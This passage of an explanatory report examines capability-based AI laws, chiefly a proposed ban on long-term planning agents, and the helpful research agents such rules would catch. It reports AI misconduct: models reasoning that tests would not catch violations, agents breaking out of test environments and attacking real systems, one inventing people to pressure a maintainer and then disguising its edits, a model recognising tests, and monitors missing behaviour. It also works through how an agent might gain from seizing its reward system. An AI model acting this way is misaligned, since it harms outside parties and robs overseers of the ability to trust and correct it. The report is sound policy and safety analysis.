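# How AI rules based on capability can catch helpful systems

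## What is the worry about capability rules catching helpful AI?

Some laws and proposed laws on artificial intelligence apply to a system because of what it can do, regardless of what its owner uses it for or what it has done so far. This kind of legal trigger is called a capability threshold. The abilities covered include planning over long periods, breaking into computer networks and automating AI research. The rules aim to stop dangerous systems before they do harm, but helpful systems often have the same abilities, so the rules may restrict or ban those too.

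A legislature might forbid any AI agent that can pursue a goal for several months, because a system that plans so far ahead might find ways around the people who supervise it. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Cohen and colleagues proposed a ban along these lines in 2024, for what they call long-term planning agents. But suppose a university laboratory uses an agent to run a drug study from March until November. The agent reads the literature, picks compounds, orders tests, waits three weeks for the results, then revises its hypothesis and orders more tests. The ban would cover this agent because it pursues a goal for several months, even though nobody would call the study sinister.

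Researchers have already built parts of that agent. *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes a group of cooperating agents that proposed experiments, interpreted the results and updated their hypotheses. They identified ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use, as a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed short strands of DNA to bind to a chosen protein and revised the designs over three rounds of laboratory tests. Against thrombin, a blood-clotting protein, 0 of 167 new designs worked in the first round, 54 of 208 in the second and 131 of 311 in the third. Against myoglobin, a muscle protein, the success rate fell from 10% to 4% in the second round, then rose to 34% in the third. A rule that stopped the agents after two rounds would have prevented that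 improvement.

Each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative, so AI systems for biomedical discovery have to reason across "horizons of days to months", according to Zitnik (2026) in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Liu, Averly and Meyer (2026), in *MADDIE*, built their drug discovery system around a central agent that changes strategy as it goes, because predefined workflows cannot adapt as a real campaign changes. There is also commercial interest in this work. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines, as well as the company's own drug programmes.

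Systems that work for months with almost no human help are rarer. *Embodied Science* (2026) uses the phrase "long-horizon autonomous discovery" only for systems that keep the whole cycle going over an extended period, including physical experiments, and most demonstrations at the time fell short of that. A ban would therefore apply partly to systems that are still being developed, and it would prevent some studies from starting.

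### How a rule picks its target

The imaginary ban covers the drug study because the legislature chose a capability as its target. It could have chosen something else.

| Target | Example of a rule | When a regulator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Duties on anyone who uses AI to decide on loans or jobs | Once someone puts the system to that use |
| Harm done | Liability for deaths or large-scale damage | After the harm |
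| Capability | Limits on systems that score above a set mark at finding software flaws | After training, by testing |
| Compute | Duties on models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Before training, by estimate |
| Developer size | Duties on firms that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | From the firm's spending, before any particular model exists |

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 of the chips for a week to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Above that threshold, the European Union's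 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold ten times higher.

Rules on use or harm are attractive because they would not restrict the drug study. *Regulating AI Requires First Knowing Its Boundaries*, a 2024 opinion piece in Government Technology, preferred them for a similar reason, arguing that regulators can measure and penalise a specific harmful use far more easily than they can measure a model's risk in the abstract.

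The weakness of rules based on use is that they act late. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, catalogued the rules of twenty jurisdictions with no leading AI developer of their own. Prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Waiting may be tolerable for a biased loan decision, since a court can order compensation, but it is a poor way to deal with an engineered pathogen.

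Rules on use can also miss dangers that begin before anyone uses the system. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a tendency to deceive, for instance, would probably develop during training, and users could do little to detect it. Excessive breadth is not unique to capability rules, and the paper adds that a rule on use can also apply very widely. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer who asked a language model to help draft a job description might have had to write an impact assessment.

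A rule meant to prevent harm needs a trigger that someone can check before the harm occurs. The ideal trigger would be risk itself. Aviation comes close to this. Under US guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wanted developers to start setting such limits for AI but judged the risk estimates too unreliable to decide cases. The alternative is a proxy, a feature that stands in for risk and is easier to check. Koessler and colleagues considered capability the more accurate of the two main proxies and compute the easier to measure.

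Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law could, at least for now, skip the proxy and name the dangerous property itself, such as a robust tendency to deceive. Experts still dispute how to measure such properties, and developers would have a reason not to look for them if finding one brought their model under the law. They propose regulating large developers instead, using annual spending on AI research as the trigger. That is also a proxy, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group that advised the state's governor, cautions against crude measures of company size. Such measures can miss a small firm with a powerful model (the report's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek) and include a large company from another industry that is only trying AI out. A trigger based on AI spending is better at excluding the large company than at catching the small firm.

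### Two kinds of error and what they cost

Any proxy will sometimes disagree with the danger it stands for. A rule is overinclusive when it covers systems that do not pose the risk it is meant to prevent, and underinclusive when it misses systems that do. For the ban on months-long planning, the possibilities look like this:

| | The rule covers it | The rule does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Rightly covered: an agent that spends months working to escape its operators' control | Missed (the rule is underinclusive): an agent that breaks into a hospital's network in an afternoon |
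| **Not dangerous** | Wrongly caught (the rule is overinclusive): the drug-study agent | Rightly left alone: a chatbot that looks up train times |

People who agree on the table may still disagree about which systems belong in which row. A supporter of the ban can reply that nobody knows the drug-study agent is safe. It has behaved well so far, but only under supervision and on this task, and a system able to plan for months might behave differently elsewhere. If that is right, the ban did not catch the agent by mistake. Much of the argument over capability rules is about how to classify such systems, and counting how many useful systems a rule covers will not settle it.

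How much a wrong placement matters depends on the burden, which is what the rule demands of a system it covers. A duty to report is a light burden. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes the burden of disclosure as low, since companies already produce much of the information for their own purposes, and a duty to report accidents requires little work unless an accident happens. The AI Act asks more of developers above its compute threshold. They must notify the European Commission, test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A licence is a heavier burden because the developer must wait for permission, and moratoriums and bans are the heaviest.

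The effect on the drug study depends on how strict the rule is. Under a reporting duty, the laboratory would file a form and continue. A testing duty might require it to hire specialists it cannot easily afford, and getting a licence might delay the study by a season. A ban would prevent the study, and most of the loss would fall on patients, who would never learn that a treatment was possible.

Even light requirements burden small firms, which lack the compliance departments of large ones, and each extra system covered takes up the time of regulators who have few technical staff. Still, filing a form is so much less of a burden than a prohibition that a crude threshold can be sensible for requiring the form even when it would be reckless as the basis for a ban. Heim and Koessler accept compute as a first filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely, but they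 oppose using it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must finally adopt.

### Vague, too wide, or aimed at the wrong thing

Critics of a capability rule may have any of three complaints in mind, and each calls for a different repair.

A capability rule may be worded vaguely. "Long-term planning" could mean planning a week or a decade ahead, so a laboratory cannot tell whether the rule covers its system. In the United States, courts can strike down a statute if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in 1926. The rule can avoid this by defining the term, for example as planning more than 30 days ahead.

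But a clear rule can be too wide. A rule for "any agent able to pursue a goal for more than 30 days" is easy to interpret, and it still covers the drug study. The precise wording even makes things worse for the laboratory, which can no longer argue that the rule doesn't apply to it. Proposals meant to be narrow can also be too wide. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier urged lawmakers to concentrate on new and dangerous abilities and leave "boring AI" alone. Yet he also suggested supervised access to systems that can predict how proteins fold, which are everyday tools in drug research. Lawmakers can fix a rule that is too wide by narrowing it or by adding an exemption, a clause that excludes a named class of systems.

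Or the legislature may have picked the wrong target. If the danger is skill at hacking, a rule about long-term planning would miss an agent that needs only an afternoon, however carefully the drafters define "long-term". An exemption for medical research would not fix that. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar complaint about compute thresholds. o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, beat many leading models at coding while almost certainly staying under the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a Californian bill of that year. Fixing this kind of mistake requires a different proxy, or several together.

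In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett listed six requirements for a legal definition. It must be precise and neither overinclusive nor underinclusive. Ordinary people should be able to understand it, officials should be able to apply it with little effort, and it should remain usable as technology changes. Schuett considered existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" overinclusive, underinclusive and imprecise. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that a definition should leave out systems that would make enforcement disproportionate.

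He then tried three narrower ways to define a rule's scope: how developers make a system, what people use it for and what it can do. The first fails because the same method can appear in both harmless and harmful systems. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can produce a program that plays board games, for example. A definition based on capability is precise and practical, but it covers some systems it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, and nobody would regulate them alike. A definition based on use is better at excluding harmless systems, but two systems with the same use can carry different risks.

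One author assigned these yes-or-no marks, and he calls them subjective. The good mark for precision is also partly due to his examples, since a machine either can or cannot move objects, whereas planning ahead comes in degrees.

Schuett's remedy is to combine elements. For example, a rule could cover facial recognition in law enforcement (a use) only when the system relies on supervised learning (a technical approach). Each added condition narrows the rule, which spares more harmless systems but can also miss dangerous ones. The remedy is weakest for the systems that most worry supporters of capability rules, since a fully general AI has no single use to write into the law. For those, he suggested that lawmakers define capabilities that could lead to such a system. A capability restricted for that reason is a precursor trait. His example was recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability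 to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that definition might also cover the DNA-designing agents whose success rate rose from zero to 42% in three rounds.

Five years later Koessler and colleagues, Schuett among them, advised AI companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding what to build and release. The two positions are compatible, because capability can be a poor guide to danger and still be the best one available. A company that crosses its own threshold can also investigate further and revise its decision, while a laboratory under a statutory ban cannot.

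Whether a ban on capability is ever worth that rigidity depends first on the danger, so this report starts with why some researchers want to ban long-term planning agents before anyone builds them. It then covers which helpful systems share the features of the dangerous ones, what the superintelligence bills of 2026 would forbid, and whether compute or autonomy separates the two groups any better. Some overlap will remain under any proxy, so the report also considers how to weigh a helpful system wrongly caught against a dangerous one missed. Lawmakers would also want to know whether they can tell that a rule is too broad before it takes effect, what earlier capability-based limits caught in practice, and how to write a rule that spares helpful systems. The report ends with how much of this the evidence settles and what would settle the rest.

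## Why do some researchers want to ban long-term planning agents before they are built?

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that governments forbid developers to build long-term planning agents above a certain level of ability. The five authors, who include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published the article in *Science* that April. They think such an agent would have a reason to escape human control well before it showed any sign of trying, so a law that applied only after bad behaviour could come too late.

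### How people become an obstacle to a reward

The argument concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes them better at collecting rewards. If people decide how much reward an agent gets, it can collect more by doing better work or by taking control of whatever delivers the reward. People might notice it taking control and cut the reward off. According to Cohen and colleagues, an advanced agent therefore has a strong incentive to "take humans out of the loop" if it gets the opportunity.

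An invented example helps to show why they worry about agents that are both far-sighted and capable. An agent can earn up to 1 point a day. If it works honestly it averages 0.9, since people sometimes mark it down. Or it can spend 30 days, earning nothing, on an attempt to seize the scoring system. The attempt succeeds with probability p and brings 1 point a day from then on. If it fails, the operators switch the agent off and it gets nothing. Over T days, the attempt pays when

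p × (T − 30) > 0.9 × T

An agent that counts only the next 100 days has no reason to try to take control, because even certain success would earn it 70 points, while honest work would earn 90. The attempt never scores higher than honest work over horizons of up to 300 days. Over 1,000 days, it has a higher expected score only if the chance of success is above about 93%. An agent with a 50% chance would therefore work honestly for the whole 1,000 days, and its record would look the same as that of an agent with no interest in taking control. Different numbers would change these thresholds, but a longer horizon or a better chance of success would still make the attempt more attractive.

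Cohen had earlier developed a more careful version with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. He explained its assumptions in 2024 on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, a US organisation. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and it must seek out information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must not have ruled out in advance that interfering with its own reward signal could bring high reward, and experimenting with that signal must not have extremely large drawbacks. Finally, there must be some course of action that the agent can expect to lead to control of human infrastructure.

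Cohen concluded that, under those conditions, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take over and set its reward to the maximum. Its main incentive would then be to prevent interruptions. The chance of an interruption never reaches zero, so the agent could always use more energy to lower it, and Cohen considers human extinction a likely side effect. He doesn't say that every agent design meets the conditions. LawZero's profile *Michael Cohen* describes most of his research as a search for designs that violate them, "with some success".

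### Why good behaviour in a test proves little

It is hard to test whether an agent would seize control, because the testers have to give it an opportunity to do so. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, presents this as the central dilemma. The agent may take a real opportunity and succeed, but a capable enough agent may recognise a fake one. Such an agent would also understand that people will release it only if it passes, so it would behave well in the test whatever it might do later.

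Cohen expects fake opportunities to work only for a while. He told the Center for AI Policy that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that the trick catches the most advanced agents of the day, but that none of those papers would apply to an agent that recognises the test.

An agent might also pass a test without recognising that it is being tested. The 1,000-day agent with even odds behaves well because a takeover is too risky, and it would behave well in a test for the same reason. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, encountered a version of this problem when it tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, but cautioned that sophisticated models might attempt it only when confident of success, and that its method might miss such behaviour.

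Tests can still show that an agent is dangerous, for example if it tries to seize control in a fake setting. But passing them cannot show that a sufficiently capable agent is safe, because a patient, dangerous agent would have the same record as a safe one. A regulator who cannot tell the two apart by their behavior has to go by their capabilities. The article therefore makes this core proposal: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents).

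That last step also requires judging how much could be lost. People board aircraft and take medicines that no test has proved perfectly safe. A ban makes sense only if the possible loss is so large that society should do without the agent until someone finds a way to show it is safe enough. Cohen believes the possible loss is that large because it would be permanent.

### What the ban would cover

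The paper defines an LTPA as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The definition depends on how a system chooses, not how long it runs, so a program that checks the level of a reservoir every hour for ten years is not an LTPA. The definition does not specify how many days or years count as "long".

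The ban would apply only to long-term planning agents that are "sufficiently capable". Cohen described these as systems that could escape human control and take over infrastructure, and said nobody can run a valid safety test on them. Regulators cannot directly measure whether an agent is that capable, so he suggested that they list dangerous capabilities that would indicate it, then estimate what resources and what kind of training would produce an agent with those capabilities.

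Training compute could serve as a rough cut-off. Cohen mentioned 10 to the "20 something" FLOP and then, perhaps, 10 to the "30 something", depending on how the next few years went. These figures differ by a factor of around ten billion, so the proposal had not settled on a threshold in 2024. *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

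Alongside the ban, Cohen and colleagues call for mandatory reporting and for controls on production and the resources it requires, so that developers cannot secretly build a forbidden agent. For other countries, Cohen suggested either restricting access to those resources or signing treaties that let each side verify compliance.

He would exempt agents trained with too little compute to pose a real threat, and systems that purely imitate people, however good the imitation. An agent that plans only for the next few minutes would fall outside the definition of a long-term planning agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues later proposed "Scientist AI", a safer alternative that is not an agent, in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

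Whether the ban covered the drug-study agent would depend largely on how its developer trained it. If the developer rewarded it for success at the end of an eight-month study, it would probably count as a long-term planning agent, and the ban would apply if it were also capable enough. A system trained to imitate the decisions of human pharmacologists would not be banned, even if it ran for just as long.

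Cohen accepted that the ban would stop some agents that would never have abused their abilities. He said that some long-term planning agents could in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody has a solid understanding of what those are or how to make them. He would relax the rule as the science improves. He was not optimistic that anyone could define precisely which agents are dangerous, and he thought it too risky to delay the ban until someone did.

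### Does the argument fit the agents that people build?

The argument fits today's agents, which run on language models, less well than it fits a pure reward-maximiser. A language model first learns to imitate human text. Cohen thinks imitation is fairly safe because a better imitator is more like a person. Predicting what a human essayist will write next may take enormous intelligence, but the resulting essay is no better at advancing a goal than the essayist's own. Cohen conceded that further training might redirect that intelligence towards another objective, and he was unsure how easy that would be.

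Developers train their models further with rewards. In 2024 Cohen called the result an "unholy hybrid". He said the models were technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, and that most of their ability came from imitation. His exemption for pure imitators would therefore have covered hardly any commercial chatbots even then. It also would not cover Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, because that model was trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that included operating websites and applications.

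In September 2026, Anthropic published figures that bear on whether rewards steer such hybrids in the way the argument requires. A classifier searched the training records of five models for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, rationalised ignoring it and then broke it. It flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. This resembles the behaviour Cohen describes, on a small and harmless scale, because the model was pursuing the score at the expense of the task. But if rewards were steadily teaching the models to cheat, the rates should have risen during training, and they did not.

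The same assessment includes a more worrying result from a version of Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tried did so. A habit of exploiting scoring flaws can therefore spread to more serious misconduct, although Anthropic trained this habit into the model deliberately.

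An agent with a short planning horizon would avoid much of the problem. Cohen's proposal, Boxed Myopic AI, puts an agent in a sealed room and divides its operation into episodes. The agent tries to maximize only the reward within the current episode. If a person in the room wants to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so the agent gains nothing from affecting the world outside, even if it understands how to do so.

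This works in theory, and Cohen says people could build it, but he admits that the box would be inconvenient for many commercial uses. It would suit the drug study poorly because test results arrive three weeks later, after the episode ends. The agent would therefore have no reason to choose first-round tests that would provide useful information for the third round.

Cohen and colleagues also extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general, because an agent with almost any long-term goal is more likely to reach it if nobody can switch it off. An agent told to make a company grow for 20 years has a reason to protect itself even if it never receives a reward signal.

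People are a counterexample to the assumption that long-term planners would tamper with their rewards. They have long-term goals, but many of them would refuse to enter a machine that fed them whatever experiences they liked. Cohen agrees that the assumption is much less plausible for humans than for reinforcement learners. When an interviewer asked him why, he said nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the difference. If human development can produce long-term planners who don't want to seize control of their rewards, some form of AI training might do so too, but a developer would need to know which one.

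*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) makes a more specific proposal, which is to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent can prefer a good ten-day run to a bad ten-day run, but it has no preference between running for ten days and running for twenty. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. For example, it would not give up anything to cut the chance of a shutdown on Friday from 50% to 10%.

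If Thornley is right, an agent can plan ahead and still let people turn it off, so long-term goals don't have to lead to resistance to control. The proof doesn't show that training can reliably give a very capable agent the preferences this requires. It also covers only shutdown, so an agent that values reward would still prefer, between two runs of equal length, the one in which it tampered with the reward.

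### What agents did on the real internet in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had also reached the outside world during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In all four, an evaluator had given Claude a hacking exercise with a hidden piece of data, the "flag", to retrieve. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

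| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library; 15 systems installed it | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into accounts of unrelated parties | Concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
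| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment |

Anthropic concluded that the models in the four cases were reckless and biased in their reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt at concealment. As far as Anthropic could tell, no model was trying to secure its reward or get rid of its supervisors, so the cases are poor evidence for the takeover that Cohen fears.

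A separate incident seems closer to his argument. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, this time with internet access switched on deliberately. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It needed to get past the project's maintainer, who reviews proposed changes, so it invented several people to pressure the maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

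Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and UK AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. This supports the part of the argument that says an agent pursuing a goal may come to treat people as obstacles. It is much weaker evidence for the rest, because the agent hid its activity from outsiders whose approval it needed, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems. The goal was also limited to a single flag, so giving an agent a modest goal does not guarantee that it will use modest methods.

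The incidents are harder to reconcile with what Cohen said about tests. He expected a capable agent to behave well once it recognised that it was being tested, but Mythos 5 treated the real world as a test and attacked it. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the setting as fake. This result is difficult to interpret because the setting really was simulated.

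A model's behaviour seems to depend on what kind of test it thinks it is in. In a hacking exercise, attacking the targets is allowed. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, found that models generally did not attack when they suspected a test of their own conduct. They think this may partly explain why the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models. They also excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. This behaviour is much closer to what Cohen predicted, and it affects the newest models most.

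Asking a model what it would do did not reliably show how it would act. Järviniemi and colleagues took the notes that Mythos 5 had made of its earlier work, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, it usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and break the rules of the exercise. It still attacked in every sample, even after sixteen additions. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would harm real people.

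Anthropic's audits before release revealed none of this because nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The company has since added one. A critic of the ban can say that testers fixed the gap as soon as they knew about it. A supporter can answer that if the audits missed a reckless agent that wrote down its reasoning and hid nothing from its testers, they are unlikely to catch a careful one.

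Better training may also help. Anthropic left out some of the exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task when it trained Mythos 5, partly because employees found the model more usable without them. It now calls this a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This weakens Cohen's claim that developers have no roadmap for making capable agents safe. However, the scores come from simulated tests, so anyone who accepts his argument will doubt that they are strong evidence about a far more capable model. Anthropic itself says that robustly aligning extremely powerful models is an unsolved problem.

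Some people who distrust tests recommend safeguards other than a ban. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* considers an earlier model whose most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic had begun using it internally. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and requiring developers to renew their authorisation. This approach has some support for models like Mythos 5, because Anthropic's newest live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another Anthropic monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's claims to be in a simulation, and about half when it could not. Monitoring also depends on people being able to stop the agent after a monitor flags it, and Cohen's proposed ban is for agents that people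 might be unable to stop.

The ban might not have covered any of the models in these incidents. The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a legislature might not consider that a long time horizon. If it set the threshold at plans of 30 days, a developer could argue that a model built for tasks of a day or two was not a long-term planning agent, even though such a model had already broken into strangers' computers.

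## Which helpful systems share the features of the dangerous ones?

A law could pick out dangerous AI by features such as long-term planning, training on outcomes, skill at finding software flaws, the ability to automate AI research, or the ability to design biological molecules. The superintelligence bills of 2026 contain a list of such precursor traits. Each of these five features is already found in helpful systems. The harm from banning any one of them depends on whether the helpful work could continue without it.

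### Planning over long periods

Cohen and colleagues worry that an agent that plans far ahead may accept a loss now in return for control later. Drug research also benefits from planning far ahead, because some tests are worth running only for what they rule out later. MADDIE, the drug discovery system whose central agent changes strategy as it goes, would be of little use if that agent considered only this week's results.

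Long tasks have quickly become common, at least in software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks them with a measure called the time horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

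The 27-hour figure is the time the task would take a person, and agents typically finish several times faster. A rule about agents that pursue a goal for more than 30 days would therefore not apply to a model just because it had a 27-hour horizon. If the doubling continued, the horizon would pass a month of full-time human work, about 170 hours, in under ten months. Even then, the agent might need only a few days, so a law that counts calendar days could miss very capable planners.

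The horizon is also an uncertain number to write into a law. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between human testers would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. Tenfold increases in the horizon are also not equally hard. Fithian (2026) calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

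Some critics think the benchmark overstates what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than those based on OpenAI's records and 41 times longer than those based on Google's. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear criteria for success, while work inside a company is messier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A legal threshold based on benchmark horizons could therefore cover a system that fails at long projects in an ordinary office.

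A developer can replace some long-term planning by cutting a project into short rounds and having a person choose the next step after each one. That would suit the drug study fairly well, since the laboratory has to wait three weeks for results anyway. It would be much less practical for a programming task, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions in a day and would have to stop for a person each time.

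### Training on outcomes

Training on outcomes rewards a model for its results and leaves it to find the method. The model may learn to cheat, as some of Anthropic's models did when they reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. It may also learn good methods that nobody showed it.

One example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 for anyone to download. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without worked solutions to copy, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. Its score on a demanding American mathematics competition for school pupils rose from 15.6% to 71%.

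Outcome training works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, where this is possible. Progress is slower where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A ban on outcome training would therefore do the most damage in fields where people can at least check whether the answer is right.

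DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate solutions written by R1. One with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6% on the competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same base model directly on outcomes. So imitation can work very well, but here it relied on R1, which had learned from outcomes.

Cohen's exemption for pure imitators assumes that the system imitates people. If a law exempted imitation of any source, a developer could train one model on outcomes where the ban did not apply, then sell a second model trained only to imitate the first. The second model would have much of the first's skill and might have picked up its bad habits.

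### Finding software flaws

Finding a flaw in a hospital's software can help an attacker break in or a defender repair the flaw. In 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winner was Atlantis, from a team led by the Georgia Institute of Technology.

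Defenders need this skill because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it. Limiting a system to the harmless part of this work is also hard. The contest rewarded systems for proving that a flaw was real by supplying an input that triggered it, and such an input is often the start of an attack. Atlantis differs from a criminal's tool mostly in who runs it, whose software it examines, and what they do with the result.

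Other tools can partly replace AI systems that find software flaws. Some programming languages rule out whole classes of memory error, and older tools called fuzzers feed a program odd inputs until it crashes. Neither deals with every kind of flaw, and rewriting old software in a safer language takes years. Banning the AI systems would also leave more flaws for anyone who ignored the ban to find. Supporters of restrictions can point out that patches reach users slowly, so a sudden increase in known flaws may help attackers first. That is a good argument for controlling who gets these systems and when, but a weaker one for banning them.

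### Automating AI research

People who want limits on automated AI research fear that progress will be too fast for anyone to check. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded to the estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasting that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Each new model might then start work on its successor before anyone had properly examined the model itself.

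Safety research is also AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, invented facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel on one kind of misbehaviour. Each read the survey, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it on a forum where the other four could build on it. The five agents continued for up to 48 hours.

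The score for each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

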